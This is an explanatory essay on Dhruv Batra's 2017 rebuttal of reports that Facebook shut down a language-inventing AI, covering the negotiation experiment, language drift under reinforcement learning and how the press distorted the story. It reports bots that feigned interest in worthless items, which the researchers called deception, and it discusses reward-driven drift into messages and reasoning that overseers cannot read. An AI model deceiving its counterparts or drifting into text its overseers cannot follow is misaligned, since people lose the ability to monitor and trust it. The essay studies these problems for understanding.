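# Dhruv Batra's 2017 reply to the stories that Facebook had shut down an AI

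## The negotiation experiment and why the bots stopped using normal English

In 2017, the computer scientist Dhruv Batra was a professor at Georgia Tech and a visiting research scientist at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). In a Facebook post on 31 July, he criticized news reports that the company had shut down an AI for inventing its own language. He called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", as Newslaundry reported in *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017).

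The AI in those reports was a pair of chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Batra and four colleagues had built them and published the work in June as *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). They chose negotiation because it takes both language and planning, and because success is easy to measure.

### The task and the human dialogues

Two agents (each a program or a person) see the same pool of five to seven objects and have to divide it by exchanging typed messages. Each has a private list of what every object is worth to it. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each agent, every object is worth something to at least one agent, and some objects are worth something to both, so the agents can't both score 10.

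One scenario in the paper has four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the bot, and the other items are worth nothing. To its human partner, a book is worth 1 point, a hat 2 and the ball 2. Neither side can see the other's point values, so each must infer from the conversation what the other wants.

When one agent signals that they have a deal, both separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries differ, both score 0. After ten turns the agents may also give up, and both again score 0. To score points, the agents must therefore understand the deal the same way, but the rules do not require that an outsider be able to follow how they reached it.

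To collect examples, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 15 cents per dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They collected 5,808 dialogues on 2,236 scenarios and held back 252 of the scenarios for testing. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. People reached a deal in 80.1% of them and scored 6.0 points on average.

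### Training by imitation, then by score

The researchers first used supervised learning, which means training a model to imitate examples. They trained a neural network to predict the next word in the human dialogues, given one side's values and the conversation so far. They used every dialogue twice, once from each side's perspective.

The resulting bot wrote fluent English but bargained badly. There are only a few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a counter-offer, so any particular acceptance tends to be more probable in human data than any particular counter-offer. A model that picks probable messages therefore gives in too often. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, illustrated this in the slides of a talk, *Deal of No Deal?*, with an exchange where one side demands everything and the imitating bot replies that this sounds good.

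The second stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The bot went through 4,086 simulated negotiations with a copy of the imitating model. After each one, the training program adjusted the bot's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make choices that had led to a high score more likely. The reward function, the rule that turns an outcome into a score, counted only the value of the objects the bot obtained.

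Since the score arrives only at the end, the program needs a way to share it out among the words that came before. The credit for a single word is:

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the bot's score in the finished dialogue and μ is the running average of its scores so far. T is the length of the dialogue, t is the word's position in it, and γ is a discount factor, set at 0.95, which gives earlier words less credit than later ones. The update makes a word more probable in that context if its credit is positive and less probable if it is negative.

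In the scenario with the two hats, the bot first asked for everything except the ball. The human partner refused, and the bot then asked for just the hats and got them, which gave it the full 10 points and its partner 6. No training update followed, because this was a test against a person, but the dialogue can still show how an update would be calculated. Suppose the average score so far was 6, about what people achieved. The last word would then receive a credit of 4, and a word ten places earlier would receive 0.95^10 × 4, or about 2.4. If the two had failed to agree, r would have been 0 and the last word would have received −6.

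The formula has no term for whether the words are English. A bot that gets two hats with a garbled message receives the same reward as one that gets them with a grammatical message, and every word it produced along the way gets a share of the credit whether or not it helped. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some initial experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations the bots were using words in ways that people would not. Researchers call this gradual departure from normal usage "language drift."

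### How the researchers kept the bots to English

A missing penalty only partly explains why strange messages would keep working. A partner trained only on human dialogues will probably respond poorly to nonsense, and the resulting poor deals discourage it. That safeguard disappears if the partner is learning too. When speaker and listener learn at the same time, they can adapt to each other and develop habits peculiar to that pair, as Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman describe in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020).

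FAIR's first remedy was to train only one bot and keep its partner fixed as the model that imitated people. Lewis and colleagues explained that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". Facebook made the same point in its blog post announcing the research on 14 June 2017, and added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", a phrase much closer to the later headlines.

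The second remedy was to make one supervised update on a batch of human examples after every four reinforcement updates, to keep the bot's language close to how people write. A review of emergent communication, the field that studies how artificial agents develop their own signals while solving a shared task, lists the 2017 method as "scheduled updates with speaker freezing" (*Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, 2023). In 2018, the laboratory tried another approach, a model that represents what a message means separately from how it is worded, so that training for better deals need not disturb the wording (*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, 2018).

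Some drift remained even with both remedies in place. Lewis and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts human-written text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. On the test dialogues, the imitating model scored 5.47 and the model after reinforcement learning scored 5.86. The researchers pointed out that this small increase might partly reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. The two models were almost level on a second measure, how highly each ranked the message a person had actually sent.

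Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, reproduced the problem in a setting where they could measure it much better. They took one program that translated French into English and another that translated English into German, and trained them together solely to improve the final German. On BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference on a scale up to 100, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One English message repeated the word "table" many times in a row and left out the word "man", but the second program still produced the correct German "mann".

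The translation experiment gives little support to the idea, often assumed in accounts of drift, that the bots abandoned English for something more efficient. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for plausible English and another for matching a picture of the scene, the English largely recovered and the German improved further, with a score of 28.08 in the best version. In that case at least, the messages seem to have drifted simply because nothing in the training constrained them to remain normal English.

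Developers of current language models face a version of the same problem. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and their developers often reward only a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that such a reward puts no upper limit on how far the working can drift from human language, whereas supervised training on a fixed body of examples does. As in the 2017 formula, the reward depends only on the outcome, so the text leading up to it can change without affecting the reward. Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the best score a model could in principle reach. This is compatible with the translation result, despite the apparent tension, because the translation programs were still well short of their best possible scores.

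The theorems concern what can happen, and in practice drift varies a good deal. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics. Reinforcement learning made two of them harder for outside models to follow than supervised training did. The third, which could solve much of the task before training, showed virtually no extra drift. Bargaining bots need not end up like the 2017 pair either. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models whose messages became firmer under reinforcement learning but generally stayed courteous. In one of its bargaining games, the share of messages with wording such as "final offer" rose from 3% to 23%.

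### How well the bots negotiated

The 2017 paper was mainly about getting better deals. Its principal new technique, called dialogue rollouts, was unrelated to the bots' drift from normal English. Before each turn, the bot generates ten candidate messages, simulates five possible continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the highest average score. A dialogue without a deal counts as 0 in the average. The researchers tested rollouts with and without reinforcement learning, against both the imitating bot and people.

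| Training and method | Score against the imitating bot | Score against people | Human dialogues ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The combined method was the only one that outscored its human partners, partly because it lowered their scores. It averaged 4.6 points, no better than the 4.7 of the bot that only imitated people, but its partners' average fell to 4.2, and more than four in ten conversations ended with both sides getting nothing. The bot tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the compliant imitating model it had practised against, but many people preferred 0 points to giving in.

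Lewis and colleagues also reported numerous cases of what they called deception, in which a bot asked for an item of no value to it and later gave it up as if compromising. They cited the dialogue about the two hats as an example, because the bot's first demand included four books that were worthless to it. But asking for nearly everything is also an ordinary opening bid, so this dialogue alone is weak evidence of a strategy.

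All of this took place in readable English. The researchers told the human partners that they were talking to other people, and few seemed to notice that they were talking to a bot. The researchers also checked the imitating bot's messages that did not appear word for word in the training data, and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent sentences.

### The Bob and Alice transcript

The garbled exchange that made the experiment famous is not in the paper. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*, a reprint of Adrienne LaFrance's June 2017 Atlantic article, presents it as one of the negotiations Facebook had observed. The Next Web (2017) has the same lines on a page dated 19 June, a day before LaFrance's article. The lines certainly came from the laboratory, because Lewis's slides show them as a result of training two bots on each other. They appear shortly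 before the slide listing the two remedies.

One bot, called Bob in the published versions, opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other, Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" until the message breaks off. The remaining lines are variations on these two. Some of the press coverage misquoted the exchange. In the version from the design magazine Fast Co. Design, which Snopes reproduces, Bob says "I can can I I everything else", which does not appear in the longer transcript.

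A spokesperson for the laboratory told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still led to successful negotiations. In other cases, she reported, the researchers adjusted the model and got bots that wrote readable messages but bargained poorly.

Some of these exchanges ended in deals, which is some evidence of coordination because a deal requires both bots to enter the same division. Four books, two hats and a ball can be split in thirty ways, so two bots choosing at random would match only about once in thirty attempts. But "sometimes" does not specify how often the bots matched, and they could also match often by following a fixed habit, such as one of them always taking the hats. The deals therefore do not establish what, if anything, the individual words meant.

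To illustrate how such a code might work, Batra told Fast Co. Design that if he said "the" five times, the listener might take it to mean that he wanted five copies of an item. He compared this with the shorthand that human communities invent. He was describing what agents do in general and did not claim to be translating Bob and Alice. Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* nevertheless applied the idea to the transcript and said, without giving a source, that the researchers believed the repetitions showed how many items each bot should take. IFLScience was more careful, calling this reading "one suggestion" that might be wrong because nobody could translate the exchange.

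Nobody appears to have published a decoding of the transcript. Snopes described the wording as "easily decipherable" but did not say what it meant. The simplest version of the counting theory is that each repetition stands for one object. Alice's first message repeats "to me" at least eight times, but no scenario in the published task has more than seven objects, so that version cannot be right if the run used the same task.

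The repetition may have no meaning. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* that the lines strikingly resembled what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their French-to-English program, which kept sending the same word because it had no incentive to end its message. The 2017 reward also had no penalty for extra words, so the same explanation could hold for Alice, although nobody seems to have tested it.

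Decoding the messages would require a record of what each one was supposed to convey. Lee and colleagues had such a record, since every garbled English sentence in their experiment came with a French original and a correct translation. They could show that one of their models used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 examples where the reference translation had "child". The published transcript of Bob and Alice's exchange doesn't include the objects being negotiated over, their values, or the final deal.

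## How a training detail became a story about a shutdown

The idea that the bots had a language of their own came from Facebook's announcement of 14 June 2017. The phrase appears near the end, where the researchers explain why they kept one bot fixed while the other learned. A few paragraphs earlier, they give the purpose of their other remedy, continued training on human language: "To prevent the algorithm from developing its own language". Anyone who read the whole post could tell that the bots had drifted from English and that the researchers had already dealt with it.

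*Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), a news report from the same day, focused on the bargaining and the prospect of a personalized digital assistant. It credits the post to Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra. So Batra had helped publicize the word "language" more than six weeks before he objected to how the press interpreted it.

### The Atlantic articles

By 16 June, the journalist Adrienne LaFrance had written about the phrase for The Atlantic. Her article, *An Artificial Intelligence Developed Its Own Non-Human Language*, accurately reported that the researchers had to "tweak one of their models" because the bots were diverging from human language. But it changed the emphasis by presenting a remark about method, which LaFrance called "a buried line", as "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted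 those words and recommended the article to people interested in poetry.

Three days later, The Next Web reported that the AI had created its own language by accident, then added "well, kinda" and called the result mostly gibberish. It also said the bots had been "left to converse freely" and had begun to "deviate from the scripted norms", though in fact there was no script. Those two phrases stayed in circulation longer than the qualifications.

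LaFrance wrote a second article on 20 June because many readers had found her first both wonderful and frightening. In it, she published the Bob and Alice transcript and compared it to the private speech of twins. Nextgov reprinted the article. She gave two reasons for the change to the model. The researchers had to make it "in order to actually follow what the bots were saying", and, she added in a parenthesis, they wanted bots that could eventually talk to Facebook's users. The second was the actual purpose, but the first makes it sound as if the researchers had lost track of a conversation and needed to get back into it, which is close to how the alarming versions told it in July.

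### Liberman on whether it was language

For the second article, LaFrance asked the linguist Mark Liberman whether the bots' exchanges counted as language. Liberman published his full answers on Language Log the same day. He began by saying that linguists don't get to decide how people use the word "language". He said they agree that vernaculars and sign languages are languages in the full sense, and most would say that body language is not. Everyone calls Python and JavaScript computer languages, he noted, even though they aren't languages in the way that English and Japanese are.

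He then asked whether the everyday word "language" could reasonably describe what the bots had developed. "Apparently so", he answered, since people already call the ones and zeros that control computer hardware "machine language", and programs usually generate those without human involvement. He also asked whether it was like a new kind of human language, such as a future version of English. "Probably not", he wrote, though he didn't have enough information to be sure. The bots used only text, whereas people speak or sign their languages and writing is an addition. It was also unclear whether the bots' messages were structured anything like human words, phrases and sentences.

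LaFrance also asked whether machines would change the definition of language, or already had. Liberman replied that in one sense they had, because the Oxford English Dictionary has a separate entry for computer languages. But he thought the Facebook bots were almost certainly not intelligent in any general sense. He wrote that setting up artificial worlds in which programs evolve ways of communicating is easy, as is building a clockwork figure that plays a keyboard. He called the bots' system "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident". He was willing to bet a substantial sum that neither the bots nor any direct descendant of their system would exist ten years later, in June 2027.

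LaFrance used most of this but left out the bet and the remark about a PR stunt. She also left out "Apparently so", the part of his answer that best fits the researchers' own usage. Facebook's phrase is defensible if "language" means any system of signals that programs use with each other. The later stories depended on a much stronger claim, that the bots' language had meanings they understood and people could not.

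### The Fast Co. Design article

Most of the July coverage goes back to an article that Wilson (2017) published in Fast Co. Design on 14 July. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can’t Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017) reproduces the article's headline and the summary beneath it. According to the summary, researchers at Facebook had noticed their bots chattering in a new language and then "stopped it."

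Mark Wilson had interviewed Batra and Lewis, and his article gives the ordinary explanation. Batra told him there was "no reward to sticking to English language", which is a fair description of the reward formula. Lewis said Facebook changed course because "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", so it required what Wilson called "plain old English".

Wilson also made the episode more dramatic. In his opening, which Snopes quotes, he suggested that Bob and Alice might be the most sophisticated negotiation software in the world. He wrote that the researchers "realized they'd made a mistake in programming", although Lewis later described the results as neither important nor particularly surprising. Wilson also called the set-up a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real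 examples.

Some of Batra's remarks were easy to read as ominous. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* repeats his comment that one special token (a word or symbol) could "mean a very complicated thought". He said people break ideas into simpler ones because human cognition is limited. He also told Wilson that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages". Both comments are about what such systems could do in general, but readers could easily take them as descriptions of Bob and Alice in an article that opened with those two bots.

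Snopes found "nary a hint of dystopian fear-mongering" in the article. That is a fair description of the opening, but less so of the headline or of a passage in Slashdot's 16 July summary, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017). In that passage, Wilson asks whether people should let AIs "gossip out of our earshot" and warns that humanity would not know what the machines were telling each other. Slashdot's readers were soon joking about Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films. Others called the story hype, and one asked whether there was any evidence that the bots were conveying anything.

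### From "stopped" to "shut down"

In "Then they stopped it", "it" most naturally refers to the chattering. The researchers stopped the bots from drifting out of English, and the rest of Wilson's article supports that reading. But "it" could also mean the AI, and a writer who reads it that way can change "stopped" to "shut down" without appearing to add anything.

On 3 August, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM published a timeline of how the story spread, from Inquisitr on 29 July to Tech Times on 30 July, and from there to the Indian news agency IANS. The wording goes back at least to 27 July, when LAist reported in a short roundup item, *A.I. Bots At Facebook Developed Their Own Language, Before Researchers Stopped Them*, that the bots had begun developing an indecipherable language and "The researchers shut it down". Here, "it" could still mean the language.

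Digital Journal removed the ambiguity with the headline "Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language". Its summary also gave a reason for the shutdown, that the system "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". The summary appears in a copy of the article that somebody had posted to the blogging site Steemit by 27 July. But the body of the article describes no shutdown and no worried researcher, and it says there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether such languages are a threat. The summary also circulated without the article, for instance on the electronics site EE Journal, which ran it on 28 July.

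These are the earliest uses that can be dated, but there may have been others. The Mary Sue's undated July article has the line "Luckily, Facebook shut the robot revolution down before it could begin", which is plainly a joke. Jokes probably helped the phrase spread, because a writer could repeat the wording without the humor.

PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* cites an earlier retelling in Digital Journal for the shutdown and adds that the bots' phrases had "spooked the researchers". It also says the AI had apparently "grown fed up" with the inconsistencies of English. It doesn't mention until the last paragraph that Facebook wanted bots that could talk with people.

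Other writers described the change as pulling the plug. On 28 July, IFLScience reported, citing Fast Co. Design, that the AI was so good at its job that "the plug was pulled". The same day, in *Researchers Pull Plug on AI After It Invents Own Language*, Macy (2017) wrote on the entertainment site IGN that programmers had "reworked the code to get the AI back on track", which is roughly what happened but doesn't match his headline.

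Tech Times then gave the story its most quoted phrase. The Santiago Times appears to have reprinted the Tech Times article, since its text contains, word for word, a passage that other outlets attribute to Tech Times. In this version, Facebook "had to pull the plug" because "things got out of hand", but a few paragraphs later the researchers shut the systems down "and then force them to speak to each other only in English". That retraining makes little sense if Facebook had switched the bots off for good.

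### The headlines and the text beneath them

TruePublica's *Robots Inventing Own Language Is Fake News* (2017) collected several of the British headlines with lines from the articles. The Telegraph's was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", although the experiment involved only programs that produced text. The Telegraph also reported that, according to the researchers, people could not crack the language and translate it back into English, and it quoted Batra's remark about bilingual speakers. But a lack of bilingual speakers doesn't make translation impossible, as Lee and colleagues later showed with the word "punk".

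The Daily Mail embellished The Next Web's loose description of bots that researchers had "left to converse freely." In its version, the bots were left alone, and "When the experimenters returned" they found the software speaking a brand-new language. Neither the paper nor Facebook's announcement describes anyone leaving or returning.

The Independent published its story under a headline about robots that "shut down after they start talking to each other". The article's original opening, which Kirkpatrick (2017) reposted on the robotics site Robohub on 31 July, said that Facebook had "shut down two artificial intelligences". The amended version said that Facebook "abandoned an experiment" and that the researchers wanted the programs to behave differently and were neither afraid nor panicking, but The Independent kept the headline. The Week also reported a shutdown in its headline, *Facebook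 shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, and denied any worry in the text.

The Forbes headline, "Facebook AI Creates Its Own Language In Creepy Preview Of Our Potential Future", didn't mention a shutdown, but the article did. In its summary of the article, TechSpective first joked about bowing down to AI overlords, then reported that Facebook "shut down an artificial intelligence engine" after developers discovered the language. TechSpective also conceded that AI is not sentient, "at least not yet".

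Gadgets 360, the technology site of the Indian broadcaster NDTV, ran a story headlined *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, and its text is more alarming than the headline. It says the bots' new language "defied the provided codes", although the programs had done what their training rewarded. The opening also quotes the phrase "things got out of hand" without attribution, so Tech Times's words look like an admission by Facebook. Fox News carried a story that went further, reporting that the company "had no choice but to shut down the system".

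### The Musk and Zuckerberg quarrel

The day after Wilson's article appeared, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and called for regulation before it was too late. On 24 July, according to the BOOM timeline, Mark Zuckerberg answered a question about this in a live Facebook broadcast, saying that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

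A runaway AI at Zuckerberg's own company now seemed to settle his argument with Musk. In *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, Tracy wrote that Facebook "finds itself in a Terminator-esque situation" just after its founder had criticized the pessimists. HotHardware's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate* ended with the two men's remarks. Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that Musk's warning and the chatbot story were both among the most popular news of July. The timing fits, since Wilson's article had been out for almost two weeks before the shutdown headlines multiplied, and the quarrel peaked in between.

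IANS went beyond the comparison and got the order of events wrong, placing the incident "just days after" the exchange between Musk and Zuckerberg. Indian outlets repeated this, and Tracy made the same mistake in the Daily Dot, an American site. IANS and Tracy both cite Tech Times, whose text, as The Santiago Times printed it, gives no date for the experiment but quotes Musk's speech from "earlier this month". A writer working only from that text could easily assume that the shutdown was recent. The Gadgets 360 article dates the discovery of the language to June, which is evidence against its own chronology.

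Facebook had published the change to the training by 14 June, nearly six weeks before Musk's tweet and a little over six weeks before the first datable reports of a shutdown. By then, the researchers had also tested the resulting English-speaking bots on people and released the code. Any runs they stopped along the way had ended before the public first heard of the experiment.

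## What Batra's post says and how far its argument holds

Batra wrote the post after returning from CVPR, a large annual conference on computer vision, to find his Facebook and Twitter feeds full of articles about "apocalyptic doomsday". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) embeds the original post, dated Monday, 31 July 2017. Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots ‘invent own language’* (2017) also reports that he posted on Monday evening. An IANS report, published by Business Standard as *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), gives the time as "late on Tuesday", but the date on the post is better evidence. The time difference doesn't explain the discrepancy, since Monday evening in California is Tuesday morning in India.

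Batra's argument takes up two paragraphs, which The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI creating its own language is nothing to be afraid of* (2017) quotes in full. He wrote that inventing languages is an old research topic, that AI agents often reach their goals in odd ways, and that changing an experiment is different from shutting down an AI. In another sentence, which IANS quoted, he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained why he wouldn't link to any of it.

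### Whether invented languages were an established field

Batra conceded that agents inventing a language may sound alarming to outsiders, but he called it "a well-established sub-field of AI, with publications dating back decades". *GlossoGen* (2026), a paper on how groups of language models develop shared codes, traces the subject to the philosopher David Lewis's signaling games of 1969. In these games, one player sees something that the other can't and sends a signal with no agreed meaning. The other player acts on the signal, and both win if the act fits what the first player saw. Signals can acquire meanings simply because both players gain from using them consistently.

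Lewis was writing about convention in general, and the economists who later studied similar games weren't building AI either. The work closest to Facebook's bots, in which neural networks learn their own signals by reinforcement learning, was much more recent, and the earliest examples in *GlossoGen* date from 2016. "Decades" is therefore a fair description of how long people have studied the question, but it overstates the age of the method.

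Batra could have cited an experiment of his own. In June 2017, a month before the shutdown headlines, he and three coauthors published *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura et al., 2017), a study of what kind of language two bots invent when they start with none.

The bots play a guessing game in a world of 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. The answering bot sees an object, and the questioning bot, which can't see it, has to find out two of its attributes, such as color and shape. Each bot sends one symbol per turn for two rounds, and the symbols mean nothing at the start. The questioner then guesses the two attributes. Both bots gain 1 point if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

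Kottur and colleagues trained the bots on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They did this with three different sets of restrictions.

| Restrictions | Symbols for questioner | Symbols for answerer | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabularies | 64 | 64 | 100% | 25.6% |
| Smaller vocabularies | 3 | 12 | 100% | 38.5% |
| Minimal vocabulary, answerer has no memory | 3 | 4 | 100% | 74.4% |

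When each bot had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions. It used its two turns to send a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, and the questioner picked out the attributes it needed. This worked perfectly for objects that already had a pair assigned to them, but not for new ones.

The smaller vocabularies had one symbol for each attribute and one for each color, shape and style, but the bots still didn't use them that way. The meaning of the answerer's second symbol depended on its first. The symbols took on fixed meanings only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between turns. For a red, filled square, the questioner could now send Y (shape) and get 2 (square), then send X (color) and get 4 (red).

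The test involved only about 13 new objects, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The main result is still clear, because all three codes worked perfectly on the training objects and only one resembled human language. A code that people can't follow is therefore a normal outcome of this kind of training, not a sign of unusual intelligence. Kottur and colleagues could also work out what the symbols meant, because they knew the object and the task behind every message.

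The comparison with Bob and Alice is imperfect, because those bots started with English and drifted away from it. Mike Lewis made this distinction in his statement to Snopes. He said that the negotiating bots had "in some sense" a simple language, and separately mentioned that other groups had published methods for making AIs invent languages from scratch. Batra's post treats the two as one subject, but this barely weakens his point that specialists had no reason to be surprised.

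### Unintuitive ways to maximize reward

Batra explains this in his next sentence, saying that agents trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". The answering bot that ignored every question is a good example, since it got a perfect score without real dialogue.

Bob and Alice's messages are a less certain example. Batra's wording suggests that the strange language helped the bots score points, but it may just have been harmless, as with the translation programs whose English got worse for no benefit. Nobody has published a test that would settle this for the 2017 bots.

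A similar problem appeared years later in a far more capable system. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone to solve problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its working between the right tags, not on the language it used. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

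DeepSeek changed two things for the next model, R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, human-like reasoning, which is close to what FAIR had done with its supervised updates. It also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the working

If English was the target language, a solution with 150 English words out of 200 would earn 0.75 for its share of English words. The program adds that figure to the rest of the reward, so it rewards the model for staying in English, which Bob and Alice's training did not do.

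To test the language reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. The model's language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, math results were comparable and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

Sullivan and Koller see this loss as consistent with their proof that limiting drift also limits the best possible score. But they caution that it is unclear whether mixing English and Chinese counts as drift, since bilingual people switch languages too.

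Their own measurements from October 2026 suggest when Batra's "often" applies. Extra drift appeared when a model had to learn something new rather than draw on an ability it already had. They also found that separate training runs drifted in different directions, even with the same starting model and data. In one example, a model that had learned to solve school mathematics problems still used ordinary English words, but it wrote about the cost of a dog to refer to the cost of grooming it.

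Some strange text seems to help models reach their answers. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who removed the illegible passages from leading reasoning models' written reasoning and found that their performance fell considerably. But Sullivan and Koller are interested in language that is new and internally coherent, and they exclude models that learn to repeat one token endlessly because an automatic grader rewards it. Alice's "to me to me to me" looks more like that repetition, although Alice's reward came from deals, not from a grader.

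### Three meanings of "shut down"

The best-known part of the post is about the word "shutdown". Batra wrote that analyzing the reward function and changing an experiment's parameters "is NOT the same as" unplugging or shutting down AI. By "parameters" he meant the experiment's settings, not the numbers inside the network. If the two were the same, he wrote, everyone who works in the field would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine". Killing a job means stopping a run of a program before it finishes.

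Batra's argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which temporarily accepts a claim to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion. If Facebook's researchers shut down an AI when they stopped a run and changed the settings, then everyone in the field shuts down AIs as part of ordinary work, and the headline describes nothing unusual.

Batra's comparison works only if the researchers had an ordinary reason for killing the job, and he doesn't mention their reason in his two paragraphs. Killing a job is unremarkable because people usually do it for reasons such as a mistake in the settings or poor results. If a researcher killed a job because the program frightened her, that would be news, even though she typed the same command.

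Lewis told Snopes that the goal was to build bots that could communicate with people and that in some experiments the bots weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments" and used additional techniques. He also repeated Batra's sentence about reward functions and parameters almost word for word, with "stop a job" in place of "kill a job". The two men clearly shared a text, so the repetition shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

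Lewis said in the same statement that the researchers stopped some experiments but didn't shut down AI. These claims can both be true because "shut down" can mean at least three things: stopping a run, ending a project, or switching off a system out of fear.

Lewis himself said that the researchers did stop runs. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Co. Design article, had this kind of shutdown in mind when BOOM asked him about it. He understood that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to speak English. He answered "probably?" to the question of whether that involves shutting them down for a moment, and added that "here's a point where literalism is difficult".

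Facebook did not end the project. Lewis said "the project hasn't been shut down", and the laboratory published more work on negotiating bots in 2018. Even writers who tried to correct the story got this wrong. The Logical Indian mocked the alarming headlines but told readers that Facebook "did shut down the project", because the AI was "too dumb" rather than too smart.

Lewis said there was "no panic", but he and Batra had an obvious interest in denying it. The paper and the announcement are better evidence because they date from June, before anybody had accused Lewis or Batra of anything. Both describe the change as a way to keep the bots' language close to human language. A Facebook spokesperson gave Rash (2017) a similar reason in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that the researchers ended the invented language because "it wasn't what they set out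 to investigate".

Rash nevertheless referred to the process "that was shut down" in his next sentence, and he was right if he meant a run. Reading the words literally is less of a problem here than Wilson suggested. "Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own language" can be literally true of a run, but readers may assume from "after" that the language alarmed somebody. Batra was right to reject that implication, although his sentence reads as if he also denied that anyone had stopped anything.

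### The charge against the press

Batra didn't identify the coverage he called irresponsible, writing that he would not link to articles or answer them individually "for fear of continuing this cycle of quotes taken out of context". He had some reason for that fear, since his remarks to Fast Co. Design about what such systems in general could do had already appeared in stories about Bob and Alice.

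Much of the coverage deserved the description. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples from that week. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?", and the Australian broadcaster Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

Batra named no articles, so he avoided sending them more readers and kept out of a quarrel with individual reporters. But readers couldn't tell whether "such coverage" included Wilson's article, for which Batra had given an interview, or only the stories other sites had based on it. An editor who wanted to correct a page had no specific error to look up. Batra also didn't mention that the phrase about the bots' own language had come from Facebook's announcement.

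The post was also an incomplete correction. The two paragraphs that circulated explain that changing an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI, but they don't describe what the researchers changed or mention that the project was continuing. BOOM emailed Batra further questions and got no reply, so readers had to get those facts from Lewis.

This restraint also did not keep his words out of misleading articles. IANS put Batra's denial first in its report, but a few paragraphs later it repeated that Facebook had to pull the plug "because things got out of hand" and that its researchers reportedly shut the systems down. The agency did not tell readers which account to believe.

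### What if nobody can read the messages?

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of robotics, raised a different worry in remarks to the Sun. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* reports that he called the episode an important milestone and said that anyone who thought it wasn't dangerous "has got their head in the sand". He argued that "We do not know what these bots are saying", and that this could be lethal if the bots were military ones. Dunya News' *The mumbling of Facebook in a subtle way* includes a longer version of the remarks, in which he added that people think they can monitor smart devices but "have no way of knowing".

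Batra doesn't answer this in his post. Something can be routine for researchers and still matter to everyone else. Bots often develop unreadable codes, and that might be a reason for more concern.

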